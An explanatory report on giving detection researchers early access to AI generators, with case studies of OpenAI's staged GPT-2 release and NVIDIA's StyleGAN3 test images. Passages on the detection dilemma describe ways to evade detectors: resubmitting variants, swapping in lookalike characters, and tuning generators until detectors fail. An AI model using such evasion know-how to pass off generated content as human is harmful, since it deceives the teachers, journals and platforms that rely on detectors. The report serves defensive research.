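# Should AI developers give detection researchers privileged access to a model before release?

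## What detection researchers would be given, and why before release

Generative AI models, or generators, produce text, images, audio and video that easily pass for human work. Teachers, journalists, scientific journals and social media companies therefore use detectors, which estimate whether a generator made a piece of content. Detection researchers in universities and companies build and test these detectors. They usually get a new generator on the day its developer releases it to the public. Some people want developers to give these researchers privileged access, meaning access the public does not have, before that day. It could include sample outputs, a copy of the model, or the secret key to a hidden mark in its outputs. The head start is the time between a researcher's first access and the public's.

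Early access is meant to shorten the delay between a model's release and the arrival of detectors adapted to it. On release day anyone can use the new generator to write essays or fake photographs, but every detector in use was built before those outputs existed. Researchers then have to collect outputs, retrain their tools, check that the new versions do not flag genuine work as AI-generated, and deploy them. How much detection worsens in the meantime varies a good deal between media and between models, and assessing it requires three measures.

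### Measuring a detector

Most detectors give each item a score, and the user picks a threshold above which an item counts as AI-generated. Suppose four AI-generated images score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five genuine photographs score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags three of the four generated images, a detection rate of 75%. It also flags one of the five photographs, a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive but lowers the detection rate to 50%.

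The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. If every generated item is paired with every genuine item, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the generated item has the higher score. The example has 20 such pairs and the detector ranks 17 of them correctly, so its AUC is 0.85, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

A detector can have a respectable AUC and still be nearly useless where false accusations do serious harm. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026), the detection company BitMind reported that its own detector reached an AUC of 0.822 on 814 video clips that had circulated online. The best commercial detector previously tested on those clips had reached 0.79. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, BitMind's detector caught only 23.6% of the fakes.

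### How large the gap is

Image detectors can fail almost completely on images from new generators. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 published detectors, as released, on images from 26 generators from 2025 and 2026. Half of the test images were genuine, so random guessing would score 50%. Most of the detectors scored about that, and three caught at most 0.2% of the generated images. The team then retrained the same designs on 12,660 images, half of them generated (roughly 240 per generator). AIDE's accuracy rose from 49.7% to 87.1%, but three other designs stayed below 60%. The most accurate detector in the comparison, a new one developed by the team, still wrongly flagged about one genuine image in ten.

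Old training data probably accounts for much of that collapse, and a detector only months out of date loses far less. Miyachi and Uys compared dated versions of BitMind's image detector on generators that were missing from the oldest version's training data. The November 2025 version scored an AUC of 0.842, and the April 2026 version, which had trained on images from those generator families, scored 0.902. A detector in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reached a mean AUC of 0.934 on 14 generators newer than the image collection its makers used to choose the final version. Neither result includes the detection rate on those generators at a low false-positive rate, where a gap would do the most harm.

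*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) follows releases one at a time, which comes close to the situation text detectors face on release day. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 versions of language models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 journal abstracts that predate ChatGPT. They trained detectors on the rewrites and set every threshold for a false-positive rate of 1%. Detectors trained on the version in question caught a median of 99.9% of its rewrites. Detectors trained only on earlier versions from the same company still caught more than 85% for 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors, but they caught only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download.

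A new text generator usually changes little for detectors but occasionally makes them fail. The two versions on which they failed were also the two whose vocabulary differed most from that of their nearest predecessor. Measuring that difference takes only a sample of text, so researchers might be able to anticipate a failure from even a modest early sample. Newness alone doesn't seem to make a generator harder to detect. *LLMTrace* (2025) plotted detection performance against the generators' release dates and found no decline for newer ones, which it attributes to the training data covering the newer models better than some old, small ones.

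Training on samples of a model's writing doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch it. When Nakajima and Mizuno trained a single detector on rewrites from all 23 versions, it still missed 33.8% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. Running 23 specialised detectors together caught nearly all of them, but falsely flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. They also tested Pangram, a commercial detector that the NeurIPS conference used in 2026 to screen one track of submissions. It wrongly flagged only one human abstract in 5,000, but labelled 79.8% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites as fully human.

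### Three kinds of detection

What a researcher needs from a developer depends on how the detector works. The most common kind is a classifier, a neural network that learns from labelled examples of generated and genuine content. It needs little from the developer besides the generator's outputs, and sometimes relatively few of those. In *LiteUpdate* (2025), 1,000 well-chosen images from Stable Diffusion 3.0 updated an existing image detector about as well as 5,000 random ones. *IncrementDET* (2026) describes a detector for AI-generated music that can add a generator within seconds from samples of its output. The same paper notes that nobody can add a private model until someone has identified some of its outputs. Until then, detection depends on how closely the model resembles known ones, as it does for any model before release.

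A second approach uses the generator's own probabilities. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then picking one. A test of this kind runs a finished text back through the model and looks at how probable each token was. One well-known version, Fast-DetectGPT, computes

D = (L − μ) / σ

where L is the average log-probability of the tokens in the text, μ is the average to expect if the model drew a token at random from its own probabilities at each position, and σ is the standard deviation of that quantity. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection*, found that D averaged 1.43 for generated text and stayed near zero for human text, across 12 models.

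Ideally the researcher computes D with the model that wrote the text. Without access to that model, the researcher has to use a stand-in, which makes the test less accurate. For text by Llama 2 (13B), Guo and colleagues report an AUC of 0.934 for Fast-DetectGPT with the true source and 0.776 with a stand-in. The two figures come from overlapping but not identical sets of texts, so the difference is approximate. A poor stand-in can make the test no better than chance. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) reports that the AUC of Fast-DetectGPT on news-style text by GPT-5-chat ranged from 0.49 to 0.85 across three stand-ins. Newer tests are less affected. The test introduced in that paper stayed between 0.81 and 0.87 on the same texts.

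Releasing a closed model does not necessarily help with this second approach. *kNNProxy* (2026) notes that OpenAI's interface to GPT-4 no longer returns the probabilities of the top candidate tokens, which one such detector relied on. A developer could give detection researchers probabilities that the public may never get.

Watermark checks depend on the developer more than other detection methods do. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the generator puts into content as it produces it, and checking for it takes a secret key. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* points out that a developer can build detectors only for its own watermark, so anyone who wants to check content from many generators needs many developers to cooperate.

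Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms*, expected detection from content alone to fail as generators improved. They thought reliable detection would require changes to the generator itself, which only its developer can make. They therefore proposed a law requiring developers to demonstrate a reliable detector before releasing a model to the public, and then to offer that detector free of charge. Besides watermarks, they suggested that a developer could keep a private log of everything its model generates and search it for matches. Their proposal would have the developer do this work, whereas privileged access would leave more of it to outsiders, who have less reason to overstate how well detection works.

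### What a developer could hand over

The least revealing option is a fixed set of samples. The developer generates a few thousand texts or images and sends them to the researcher, who can train a classifier on them or measure how much they differ from older outputs. But the researcher cannot choose the prompts, and so cannot test how well detection works in another language or when a user asks for a style meant to evade it. The developer cannot recall the files, though they reveal little beyond what the public will be able to produce on release day. Supplied samples can also come with permission for research use and save researchers the cost of generating their own. Nakajima and Mizuno left Anthropic's Claude models out of their study because of the company's requirements for the use of outputs, and Ding and colleagues reused existing images from five generators to save money.

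With a monitored sampling interface, researchers send their own prompts to a model that stays on the developer's servers, so they can cover topics, languages and evasive prompts that a fixed set leaves out. If the interface also returns token probabilities, they can run probability tests with the true source model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which is about safety testers, calls plain querying "black-box" access and querying with probabilities "grey-box" access. It warns that an outsider can use these probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture. The safeguards it lists include accounts that expire automatically and logs of what each user did. The developer can close the interface at any time, but researchers keep the outputs they have already collected.

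A detector API is an online service that checks content for users without exposing the detector or the watermark key. Researchers can use it to measure detection and false-positive rates on their own material, including images they have compressed or text they have paraphrased. They learn how well the developer's detector works, but this may not help them much in building another. The developer can limit the number of queries or withdraw the service.

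Weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, give researchers nearly everything, including unlimited samples, exact probabilities, and the chance to alter the model and see whether detection still works. But the developer loses control of the weights once it shares them. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021), in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, note that an organisation can withdraw access to a detector it hosts, but once it has shared a trained copy, it cannot know whether an outsider has compromised the recipient. They add that similar concerns apply to generators. A contract can require researchers to delete the weights, but the developer cannot be sure that every copy is gone.

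The watermark key is a much smaller file and carries a different risk. Researchers who hold it can check any amount of content without showing it to the developer, and can look for weaknesses in the scheme that an API would hide. They can also tell which edits remove the mark, and anyone who steals the key from them can do the same. The developer can switch to a new key for future outputs, but detecting the mark in earlier outputs will still require the old one.

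### The detection dilemma

Before the current generators existed, researchers debated the closely related question of who should have access to deepfake detectors. In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, and the human rights organisation WITNESS brought together about 50 organisations to discuss it. *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology* (Stray, Ovadya and colleagues, 2021), written about that work, describes a "detection dilemma", in which a detector becomes easier to evade as more people can use it. The simplest method is to make many slightly different versions of a fake and submit each one until one passes. Leibowicz and colleagues estimate that an evader needs about 1,000 variations on average to get past a detector that catches 99.9% of fakes, which is little work for a computer.

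Stray and colleagues set out six levels of access to a detector, from the most open to the most closed:

1. Complete access to the source code, the training data and the working program.
2. A program that users run on their own computers.
3. An online service open to anyone.
4. A secured online service for vetted users.
5. Detection on demand, in which someone without the tool forwards an item to an ally who has it.
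6. Access for the detector's developer alone.

The important difference is between the second and third levels. A user who has the program can test unlimited variations without anyone noticing, but the operator of an online service can record queries and suspend an account that sends a suspicious number of them. The first level adds another danger, because an evader can learn from the training data which kinds of fake the detector has never trained on.

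Keeping every detector private also has drawbacks. Large companies already hold many of the strongest detectors privately, and Stray and colleagues worry that journalists, courts and civil society groups, especially outside rich countries, are left with tools that evaders have learned to beat. Leibowicz and colleagues add that too little sharing slows research, so few defenders keep up with the generators. Both papers leave open who should choose the trusted users. A developer that offers early access to some detection researchers would also have to decide who gets it.

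The six levels describe access to the detector, but privileged access before release is mainly access to the generator. Giving a researcher samples from an unreleased model, or even its weights, does not show an evader how any detector works, so it does not raise the dilemma. The dilemma returns when the developer shares a detector API or a watermark key, and again when researchers decide how openly to publish a detector they built with early access. A team could get samples under a strict agreement and then release its finished detector at the first level, including the training data.

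Supporters argue that early access would let researchers retrain and check their detectors before fakes from a new generator begin to circulate. One objection is that every outsider who holds an unreleased model or its key adds another way for it to leak. The other is that a better detector is also a better training target, because someone can adjust a generator until the detector no longer flags its outputs.

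## GPT-2 in 2019: weights for partners, samples for everyone

In 2019 OpenAI gave a few outside researchers early access to GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. The company feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or fill social media with automated posts. It therefore released four versions over nine months, from the smallest to the largest, and studied the risks between releases. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) is OpenAI's account of that process. Even the largest version was small and clumsy by current standards, so the detection results from that time are mainly of historical interest.

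| 2019 | What OpenAI released to the public |
|---|---|
| February | Weights of the smallest model (124 million parameters) |
| May | Weights of the 355-million model, samples from all four models, a simple detector |
| August | Weights of the 774-million model, a template for sharing models with partners |
| November | Weights of the largest model (1.5 billion), a stronger detector |

Four institutions became partners and could study the larger GPT-2 models before their release. Each signed a legal agreement to receive the model, used a secure interface to sample from it, or did both. The University of Texas at Austin was to study how well statistical methods detect GPT-2's text after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower collection of texts), and whether a detector for one model works on another. The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC)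 looked at how extremists might use GPT-2, Cornell University studied how readily people believe its text, and the University of Oregon studied its biases. OpenAI named the partners in August, so they had a head start of at least two months on the largest model.

Everyone else got samples. In May, six months before it released the largest weights, OpenAI published 500,000 training samples from each of the four models, 250,000 at each of two settings. It also published 250,000 human-written documents from WebText, the collection of web pages used to train GPT-2, and samples from a version of the full model fine-tuned to write Amazon reviews. Anyone could download the files without applying or signing anything.

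### The partners' agreement

OpenAI published a summary of the agreement so that other developers could adapt it. Partners received a free licence to use the model for internal research on language processing, limited to the approved uses listed in each partner's contract. They could not pass the model to anyone else, use it commercially, or publish derivative works without permission.

The ban on sharing the model protects against leaks, because anyone with a copy could post it online, but it also stops a partner from letting another laboratory rerun its experiments. The ban on commercial use protects OpenAI's business, but it excludes companies that want to use early access to build detectors they sell. The rule on derivative works could affect academic detectors as well. A detector made by retraining GPT-2's weights would probably count as a derivative work, so the partner would need permission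 to share it. It is less clear whether a classifier trained only on GPT-2's outputs would count.

The partner had to update OpenAI on its research every four weeks and submit a written report on its main findings at the end. These reports informed the staged release. In August OpenAI said that a partner's findings could still change its plan to release the largest model. Reporting takes little time, but some academics will not want to show unfinished work to the company whose product they are studying.

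Partners also had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher and get written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The company therefore could not block a paper merely because it made GPT-2 look bad. This limit protects detection researchers less than most, because their papers often describe what makes a detector fail, and a cautious reviewer could call that unsafe. A team with only two or three months of early access would also lose a third to half of it to the review if it wanted to publish before the release.

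The liability terms were the most one-sided, limiting OpenAI's liability but not the partner's. Unlimited liability gives a partner a strong reason to guard the weights and makes it pay if its carelessness does harm, although payment can't recall weights that are already online. A large university with its own lawyers might accept that risk, but a small non-profit, a newsroom or an independent researcher probably could not.

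Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice, so a partner could lose access without having broken any rule.

Solaiman and colleagues say these agreements took extensive negotiation. They suggest vetting researchers once and then giving them several models under the same terms, as some genomics projects do with their data. They acknowledge that each additional partner makes a leak or hack more likely. OpenAI mentions no leak from any of the four partners in its accounts of the release.

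### What OpenAI's detectors caught

OpenAI's own detection experiments started with a simple classifier. It counted words and pairs of words, gave more weight to the distinctive ones, and used logistic regression (a standard statistical method) to estimate the probability that GPT-2 had written the text. Humans wrote half the test texts, so random guessing would score 50%.

The results depended heavily on the sampling method, the rule by which the generator picks each token from its probabilities. OpenAI's experiments covered three:

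- **Temperature 1** draws from the model's probabilities as they are, so very unlikely tokens occasionally appear.
- **Top-K 40** draws only from the 40 most probable tokens.
- **Nucleus sampling** draws from the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 90%. The group is small when the model is confident and large when it isn't.

On temperature-1 text, the simple classifier was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. On Top-K text, it was right 97% and 93% of the time. OpenAI also tried a test that needed no training, which set a threshold on the total probability that the largest GPT-2 gave to a text. This test was right 83% to 85% of the time on Top-K text, less often than the simple classifier, which counts words.

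Accuracy dropped to 76% when OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews but kept using the original model for detection. The report gives no directly comparable figure from before the fine-tuning, so the size of the drop is unclear. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, and a detector's maker cannot know in advance which texts they will use.

The strongest detector used RoBERTa, a language model that processes text in both directions and is not built to generate it. OpenAI trained it to distinguish GPT-2's output from WebText documents, and it classified about 95% of texts correctly in tests on the largest GPT-2. Accuracy rose with text length, passing 90% at around 70 English words.

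OpenAI then checked whether a RoBERTa detector trained on one kind of GPT-2 text would work on another. It trained one detector for each combination of the four model sizes and three sampling methods, and tested each detector on all twelve kinds of text, using 5,000 human documents and 5,000 generated ones per test. A detector trained on nucleus samples from the smallest model scored 99.3% on that model's nucleus samples but only 79.3% on the largest model's. A detector trained on the largest model's nucleus samples worked well on both, scoring 96.0% on that model's and 96.9% on the smallest model's. This is a problem for anyone preparing for a more capable generator, because before its release they have only weaker models to train on.

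Changing the sampling method could reduce a detector's accuracy even more than changing the model. A detector trained on Top-K text from the largest GPT-2 scored 50.2% on temperature-1 text from the same model, no better than guessing. It had probably learned to identify generated text by its lack of rare words, but temperature-1 text has plenty of them.

Even 95% was too low for use on a large platform. In August OpenAI estimated that a deployed detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Suppose a site receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are AI-generated, and its detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would flag 9,500 generated posts and 49,500 human ones. At 99.9% it would flag 9,990 generated posts and 990 human ones, which moderators might be able to check. OpenAI concluded that platforms would also have to rely on human judgement and on metadata, such as how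 quickly an account posts.

In November OpenAI published the RoBERTa detector along with the largest weights. It acknowledged that evaders could use the detector too.

### What the partners found

CTEC fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist. The models quickly picked up the vocabulary and arguments of their sources. CTEC then ran a small sample of their output through the online version of GROVER, a detector from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. GROVER labelled most of this text as human, though it had done much better on text from the ordinary GPT-2. It correctly identified nearly all the human text.

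CTEC argued that such a detector could still be useful. If it almost never flags human writing, even one or two flags per hundred posts from a single network would give experts reason to suspect a language model. But this depends on how rare false positives are. A 2% detection rate produces 20 flags in 1,000 posts. That would stand out if the detector flagged only about one in 1,000 human posts, but it would be much weaker evidence if the detector flagged ten. Researchers can't tell those two false-positive rates apart with a small sample.

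CTEC's description of its method omits the size of GPT-2 it used, so it is hard to know whether the work required unreleased weights. It did require weights of some kind, because CTEC fine-tuned the model, which it couldn't have done with only a fixed set of samples.

The Cornell study needed only text from the models. OpenAI generated 300 news stories with each of the three larger models, all from the opening sentence of one New York Times article about a North Korean ship. Sarah Kreps of Cornell and her co-author Miles McCain used a program to remove stray advertisements, then showed the stories to 200 people per model. Readers rated how believable, accurate and clear each story was, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 10. The 355-million-parameter model averaged 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The difference between the last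 two was not statistically significant.

OpenAI said this small increase in credibility made it more inclined to publish the largest model. A study based on one opening sentence is weak evidence for a decision about a general text generator, but outside researchers did inform OpenAI's choice before it became irreversible.

The University of Texas was the partner whose main subject was detection, but OpenAI's final report included no results from it. Its work seems to have appeared in July 2022, more than two and a half years after the public got the largest weights. *Cross-Domain Detection of GPT-2-Generated Technical Text* (Rodriguez, Hay and colleagues, 2022) came mainly from the university's Applied Research Laboratories. The link to the partnership is not certain, but the topic matches closely, and OpenAI thanks co-author Ravi Srinivasan for feedback in its report. According to the survey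 *Machine Generated Text* (2022), the study adapted a RoBERTa detector from physics papers to biomedical ones and found that a few hundred examples labelled by experts improved it greatly. The finding is useful, but it came far too late to help anyone prepare for GPT-2.

### GROVER and the case for releasing generators

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, who built GROVER, thought that withholding generators would weaken defenders. GROVER writes a news article to fit a given headline, date, author and publication. To turn it into a detector, they added a small output layer and trained the model to label articles as human- or machine-written. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), they trained detectors on 5,000 articles by GROVER and 5,000 by people, then tested them on 8,000 others. When the largest GROVER had written the articles, a GROVER detector of the same size was right 91.6%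 of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best detector built on another model.

Much of that gap comes from size. The largest GROVER had 1.5 billion parameters, and none of its rivals had more than 355 million. A GROVER detector with 355 million parameters scored 79.5%, 9 points ahead of the best rival of that size, and at 124 million the lead shrank to under 4 points. GROVER was also trained entirely on news, whereas GPT-2, one of the rivals, was trained on general web pages.

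Zellers and colleagues do offer a good explanation for why a generator might be especially good at recognising its own text. With nucleus sampling, every token comes from the top share p of the generator's probabilities. If human writing followed those same probabilities without the cut-off, the chance that all n tokens of a human article fell inside the top share would be

pⁿ

A generator that samples with p = 0.96 excludes the least likely tokens, which make up the last 4% of probability at each step. The chance that a human-written article of 500 tokens contains none of them is about one in 700 million, so an article with none is almost certainly machine-written. But a detector can only check this if it knows which tokens the generator excludes, and a different model would exclude different ones.

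Another experiment tested how well detectors work when their makers have very few samples from the new generator. Detectors trained only on 16 to 256 articles from the largest GROVER model stayed near 50% accuracy. Filling the training set up to 5,000 with articles from the 355-million-parameter GROVER raised accuracy to around 78%. As the share from the largest model grew, accuracy approached 92%. So a few early samples can help a lot if a detector's maker already has plenty of text from a similar, weaker model, but several thousand help considerably more.

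Zellers set out the wider argument in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. He thought GROVER could do little damage, since its articles were easy to detect and a propagandist would have to steer it by hand. He argued that a serious adversary could train a bigger model anyway, because the largest GROVER had cost only about $35,000, and that defenders needed the weights to study attacks properly. He expected that an interface that let researchers sample from a model without seeing its weights would either fail to stop misuse or hamper research on defences. He also noted that OpenAI had let journalists try the full GPT-2 while initially offering disinformation researchers only a demo of a weaker version.

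OpenAI agreed that releasing a generator could help defenders, but replied that it also enables misuse and that no defence is impenetrable. Its experiments also found that RoBERTa, which cannot easily generate text, was consistently better at detecting GPT-2's output than a GPT-2 model of the same size. If that holds in general, people building a detector need the generator's outputs much more than its weights.

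The two results may be compatible. GROVER's detectors were trained on 5,000 generated articles, while OpenAI had hundreds of thousands of samples. A detector built from the generator has a bigger advantage when there is little other data to learn from. Later work on probability tests also suggests that another model can often stand in for the generator. *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2023) tried 23 models as detectors of text from 15 others. On average, OPT-125M, a small public model, came within 0.07 AUC of the generators' performance at detecting their own text. Stand-ins have since done much worse on text from some newer models, such as GPT-5-chat.

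OpenAI and the GROVER team behaved more alike than their arguments suggest. The GROVER team published its smaller models and sent the largest only to researchers who applied. It had approved more than 30 teams by the time of Zellers's essay, compared with OpenAI's four partners. Zellers admitted that vetting applicants took a lot of time and that his team had made up the rules alone.

### How far the public samples went

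OpenAI's transfer experiment makes it possible to estimate how much early access to GPT-2 helped a detection researcher. Nucleus samples from the largest model were the hardest to detect. The table shows how well a RoBERTa detector detected them after training on different kinds of material, and when the public could first get each kind.

| Training material | Public from | Accuracy on nucleus text from the largest model |
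|---|---|---|
| Nucleus samples, 124-million model | February (weights) | 79.3% |
| Temperature-1 samples, largest model | May (dataset) | 77.2% |
| Top-K samples, largest model | May (dataset) | 73.3% |
| Nucleus samples, 774-million model | August (weights) | 95.7% |
| Nucleus samples, largest model | November (weights) | 96.0% |

The public dataset used two sampling settings, and neither was nucleus sampling, which researchers developed that same year. A detector trained on only one half of the dataset would have missed much of the text that a well-informed evader could produce in November. Training on both halves might have worked better, since OpenAI found that mixing sampling methods made detectors more robust. OpenAI trained the detectors it released in November on a mixture of temperature-1 and nucleus text.

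A partner with a sampling interface could have generated nucleus text from the largest model, if the interface offered that setting. This might have been an advantage from May to August. After August it offered almost no advantage on this test, because anyone could draw nucleus samples from the public 774-million-parameter model and get within 0.3 percentage points. The staged release of weights did more to close the gap than the samples did. It worked because the four models shared the same design and training data.

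The dataset was more valuable for the amount of research it allowed. Detection work in 2019 came mostly from people outside the partnerships, as MIT Technology Review noted in August. Some used OpenAI's smaller public models, and others trained their own generators. A Facebook team reached 93.8% in one setting with its own generators. Another group built GLTR, which highlights improbable words and raised untrained readers' accuracy at spotting generated text from 54% to 72%. Salesforce AI Research's *A Language Detector for Identifying Machine-Generated Text* describes training RoBERTa on 250,000 human documents and 250,000 generated ones, the same numbers as in one part of OpenAI's dataset. Salesforce's GPT-2 detector also worked fairly well on text from CTRL, the company's own generator.

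Open samples and the smaller models' weights were nearly as useful for building a general detector as privileged access could have been. They were less useful for studying what people might do with the largest model itself, such as fine-tuning it on propaganda, though outsiders could run much the same experiments on the 355-million and 774-million-parameter models some months before the final release.

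Withholding the largest weights was also becoming less effective. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and two researchers at Brown University published a similar model that month. If someone else releases an equivalent generator first, partners have less time to study the model before the public can use a similar one.

We can't tell from this whether early access prevented any harm. OpenAI monitored for misuse and found people discussing it but very little evidence of anyone attempting it, and it admitted that it could not easily observe governments or skilled criminals. With so little known misuse, a poor detector would have looked as successful as a good one.

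### Text classifiers since GPT-2

Classifiers became much less reliable with the move from GPT-2 to chatbots. OpenAI withdrew a later text classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy, according to *Transformer and Hybrid Deep Learning Based Models for Machine-Generated Text Detection* (2024). Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere then built RAID, a large benchmark for text detectors. One of them, Chris Callison-Burch, told Penn Engineering that detectors trained on ChatGPT were "mostly useless" on text from other models such as Llama, and vice versa.

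Nakajima and Mizuno's 2026 detectors usually worked on a company's next model, much as GPT-2's 774-million-parameter version could stand in for the largest. The exceptions were GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, for which early samples from the actual model would have been useful.

Samples from the generator are less useful for detecting text that people alter after generating it. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a RoBERTa classifier on five kinds of writing, from Reddit posts to scientific papers, and found an AUC of 1.000 on all of them. The classifier still scored 95% on paraphrased text, but dropped to 59% on text with letters swapped for near-identical characters from other alphabets. Anyone can make that swap on any model's output, so detector developers can prepare for it without waiting for a new generator.

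## StyleGAN3 in 2021: test images shared before the code

In 2021 the chipmaker NVIDIA gave detection researchers images from StyleGAN3, a new generator of realistic faces, before it published the code. StyleGAN3 is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network makes images, a second learns to distinguish them from genuine ones, and the competition improves both. In its predecessor, StyleGAN2, fine detail tended to stick to fixed positions in the picture instead of moving with the face. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021) corrected this with small changes to the design, described in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks (StyleGAN3)*. The new images scored about as well for realism as the old ones, but StyleGAN3 works very differently inside from StyleGAN2.

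The researchers belonged to Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. They received StyleGAN3 images and 27,000 genuine photographs that NVIDIA had never released. NVIDIA withheld the weights and code from them until the public release in October. Luebke describes the collaboration from NVIDIA's side in *How Researchers Use NVIDIA AI to Help Mitigate Misinformation*. Edward Delp of Purdue University, who led one of the teams, told the company that this "early access" had helped researchers build better detectors.

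### A test set, with training forbidden

The teams could train their detectors on anything except StyleGAN3 images and the genuine images in the test. *Detecting GAN-generated Images by Orthogonal Training of Multiple CNNs* (Mandelli, Bonettini and colleagues, 2022) gives this rule and describes the detector they built at the Politecnico di Milano. Each score therefore measured how well a detector worked on images from an unseen generator. Training on StyleGAN3 images would have reduced the task to recognising a known generator, which Luebke considers comparatively straightforward.

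The unreleased photographs made the test fairer. StyleGAN3 learned human faces from a public collection of 70,000 photographs that many detectors also train on. A detector will probably classify a photograph it has trained on as genuine, so testing on the public photographs would have made false positives look rarer than they are. The 27,000 new photographs came from the same source as the public ones, so a detector couldn't separate them from StyleGAN3's images using only differences in cropping or subject.

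Because the rules barred training on the images, the test itself gave nobody a detector adapted to StyleGAN3 by release day. The teams learned which of their existing detectors would work and how much compression would hurt their performance. This is useful to anyone choosing a tool, but supporters of early access usually want more. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-2 dataset consisted mostly of samples to train on. A developer could serve both purposes by sharing images as a test and letting researchers train on them once the scores are in.

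Such a rule depends on trust, because the researchers hold the files. The SAFE challenge, a 2025 contest in detecting AI-generated video, avoided the problem by never releasing its data. Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection*, explain that teams uploaded their detectors, at most three a day, and the organisers ran them on computers cut off from the internet. A developer could test detectors on an unreleased model in the same way, without handing over any images.

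### How three detectors scored

The Milan detector came first, with an AUC of 0.9995. It combines five neural networks, each trained on a different mix of images, such as only animal faces or only human faces. Each network examines about 200 small patches of an image and labels the whole image as generated if even one patch looks generated. Mandelli and colleagues chose this rule because anyone can collect a wide variety of genuine photographs, whereas new generators keep appearing.

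Kitware (2021), a software company with DARPA funding, reported an AUC of 0.92 for its detector on the StyleGAN3 test data. So some detectors performed far better than others on the new generator's images.

NVIDIA also highlighted GAN-Scanner, which Yaser Yacoob developed at the University of Maryland. It searches for an input that makes StyleGAN2 reproduce a given face. If the copy is nearly perfect, a GAN probably made the face, because genuine faces are slightly harder to reproduce. Luebke wrote that GAN-Scanner reached "up to 95 percent accuracy" on StyleGAN3 images without having trained on any. Yacoob's paper, *GAN-Scanner*, reports much lower results. He tested one version for fully visible faces and another for partly covered ones.

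| Share classified correctly | Full-face version | Partial-face version |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased genuine photographs | 92.7% | 86.7% |
| StyleGAN3 images | 60.1% | 82.8% |
| StyleGAN3 images, rescaled and compressed | 42–43% | 65–67% |

The better version would correctly classify about 85% of an even mix of the photographs and the intact StyleGAN3 images. Yacoob's page describes the detector in early 2021 and mentions later improvements, which may explain NVIDIA's higher figure.

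### Compression, edits and altered models

Social media sites routinely shrink and compress images, which weakens the traces that detectors rely on. NVIDIA included some resized and compressed faces in the test, but a single overall score doesn't show how well detectors did on them. One of the Milan networks, trained without compressed images, scored an AUC of 0.9999 on intact StyleGAN3 faces but 0.42, worse than chance, on resized and compressed ones. The combined detector still scored 0.9995 on these because other networks in it had trained on compressed images. Detector developers can do this training without any access to the new generator.

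The test did not cover edited pictures, such as a generated face pasted into a genuine photograph. It also left out fine-tuned versions of StyleGAN3, which anyone could make after the release because NVIDIA published the weights and instructions for fine-tuning them on a single graphics card. GAN-Scanner's other results suggest that images from altered models can be hard to detect. It detected more than 99% of the faces from one editing tool based on StyleGAN2, but only 27% to 38% of those from MobileStyleGAN, a reduced version of StyleGAN2.

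False positives were a problem too. GAN-Scanner wrongly flagged 7% to 13% of the unreleased photographs, far too many for a large platform.

### Detectors facing newer generators

If the Milan detector could recognise StyleGAN3 images almost perfectly without having trained on them, researchers hardly needed samples in advance. Later work seemed to strengthen this objection. *Raising the Bar of AI generated Image Detection with CLIP* (Cozzolino et al., 2024) describes a detector built on CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. With only a handful of example images from one generator, the detector also worked on images from commercial tools such as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v5.

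But StyleGAN3 was unusually easy to detect for an unseen generator. The Milan team had trained on images from its direct predecessor, StyleGAN2, which learned from the same collections of photographs and made the same kinds of face. Most of today's image generators aren't so similar to a well-studied one, and they can depict almost anything. In *OpenFake*, Livernoche, Arodi and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the CLIP detector on images from more recent generators. Its AUC was 0.60, and it caught only 10% of the images from Midjourney 6.

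DARPA had hoped that detectors could look for mistakes in what a picture shows. Its *SemaFor* page gives the example of mismatched earrings and warns that people can often fool purely statistical detectors with little effort. Finding such mistakes has become harder. Mila, the Quebec research institute behind OpenFake, reports in *Unmasking deepfakes with AI* that the latest generators have corrected most of the visible ones, such as extra fingers and garbled text. Detectors now have to rely on faint traces that vary from one generator to another.

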